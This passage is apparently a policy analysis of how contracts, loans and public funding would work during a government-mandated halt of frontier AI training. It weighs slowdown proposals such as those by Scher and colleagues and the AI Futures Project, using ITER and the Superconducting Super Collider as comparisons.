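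Federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved. Annual budgets therefore make a halt easier for the government, but they also make it harder for the supplier to borrow, because a lender would hesitate to lend $25 billion for chips if the customer might have no budget the next year. Congress can authorize multi-year contracts, often with a capped payment to the supplier if it later stops funding them, and the supplier could borrow against that payment.

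In an international project, one member may also stop paying. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the construction cost of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, and six other members, including the United States, pay about 9 percent each. For 2008, the US administration requested $160 million for ITER, but Congress approved about $11 million.

Suppose five governments each paid a fifth of the $12 billion for the example campus and one stopped paying. The cloud company would receive $9.6 billion, and its coverage ratio would fall from about 1.4 to 1.05, low enough to breach the terms of many chip loans. The other four governments could each pay an extra $0.6 billion, but the company would want them to agree to this before it borrowed. ITER's treaty is stricter, since a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost.

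Public backing would ease the pressure on labs but could give governments their own reason to resume training. A government that covered shutdown costs for ten sites like the example campus would pay $90 billion a year until the halt ended. Its finance ministry might then press for training to restart even if the labs were content to wait.

In 1993, Congress saved money by canceling the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Ending government support for idle data centers, by contrast, would save money only if training resumed or the owners bore the loss. A one-time termination payment creates less pressure to resume training than yearly rent does, because resuming would not recover the payment.

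The form of public backing therefore matters as much as the amount. A fund built from fees collected before the halt would not add to annual government spending, at least until it ran out. A government that owned shares in the labs, or wanted better models for its own use, would have a reason to resume training however it had arranged the contracts.

### Owners and contracts in slowdown proposals

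Detailed slowdown proposals tend to focus on what companies may do with chips and how others can check that they comply. Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay in place under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to monitored sites and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues include some compensation in their draft. Governments could buy chips outright or offer owners subsidized electricity, and according to the commentary, the US might centralize chips by using its power to take private property with compensation. But the purchase programs are mainly a way to find small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-sized chips and give them no role in finding domestic clusters of 10,000 or more.

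Several of the draft's rules would affect data center leases, power contracts and loans, although it does not address any of them. If inspectors could not verify how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. A cloud company might then lose its payments from the lab while still owing its landlord and lender. A lender that seized chips would need approval to move them and would have to give 14 days' notice. On the other hand, the draft restricts research into better chips, so existing ones might go out of date more slowly and hold more of their value as collateral.

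The draft would also have the US and China, as the first members of the coalition's executive council, jointly fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions. However, the draft does not commit that budget to paying for idle capacity.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses more on revenue. Its simplest option would require labs to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave any remainder idle. A more flexible option would require at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the labs publish. The discussion of freed compute covers how labs should use it, but not compensation or the labs' contracts with suppliers.

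The 70 percent minimum could still leave labs short of money. If they now use 30 percent of their compute for customers and total customer spending stays the same, each chip serving customers would earn about 43 percent of what it earns now. The safety minimum would take up another $3 billion a year of capacity on the example campus and bring in no revenue. A government could rent that quarter of the campus for public research on AI safety, so taxpayers would get research in return for their money.

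This would require much larger budgets than some current proposals call for. The think tank IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI. That sum would rent the example campus for about two and a half days. IFP favors incentives for moving resources toward inference and safety, but leaves open whether the government should influence where they go.

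The AI Futures Project's longer-term Plan A would slow AI development through a deal between the US and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial equipment for checking compliance would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. One year of full payments on the example campus would exceed the cost of that equipment.

Plan A could also make chips worse collateral. Under the plan, suppliers could send new chips only to licensed customers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, so a lender might find fewer buyers after a default. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that each side could destroy the other's compute if it accepted the same loss in return. Lenders would probably want a public guarantee against such destruction. The critique also objects that the plan has almost no procedure for deciding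 which uses of compute governments would allow. Without one, a lender could hardly estimate what the chips would earn.

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI is safe to develop, which they think could take decades. Standby rates and standstills mostly postpone payments, and a reserve eventually runs out. A halt that long would outlast the leases, so companies and governments would have to agree early on which contracts to end and who would pay.
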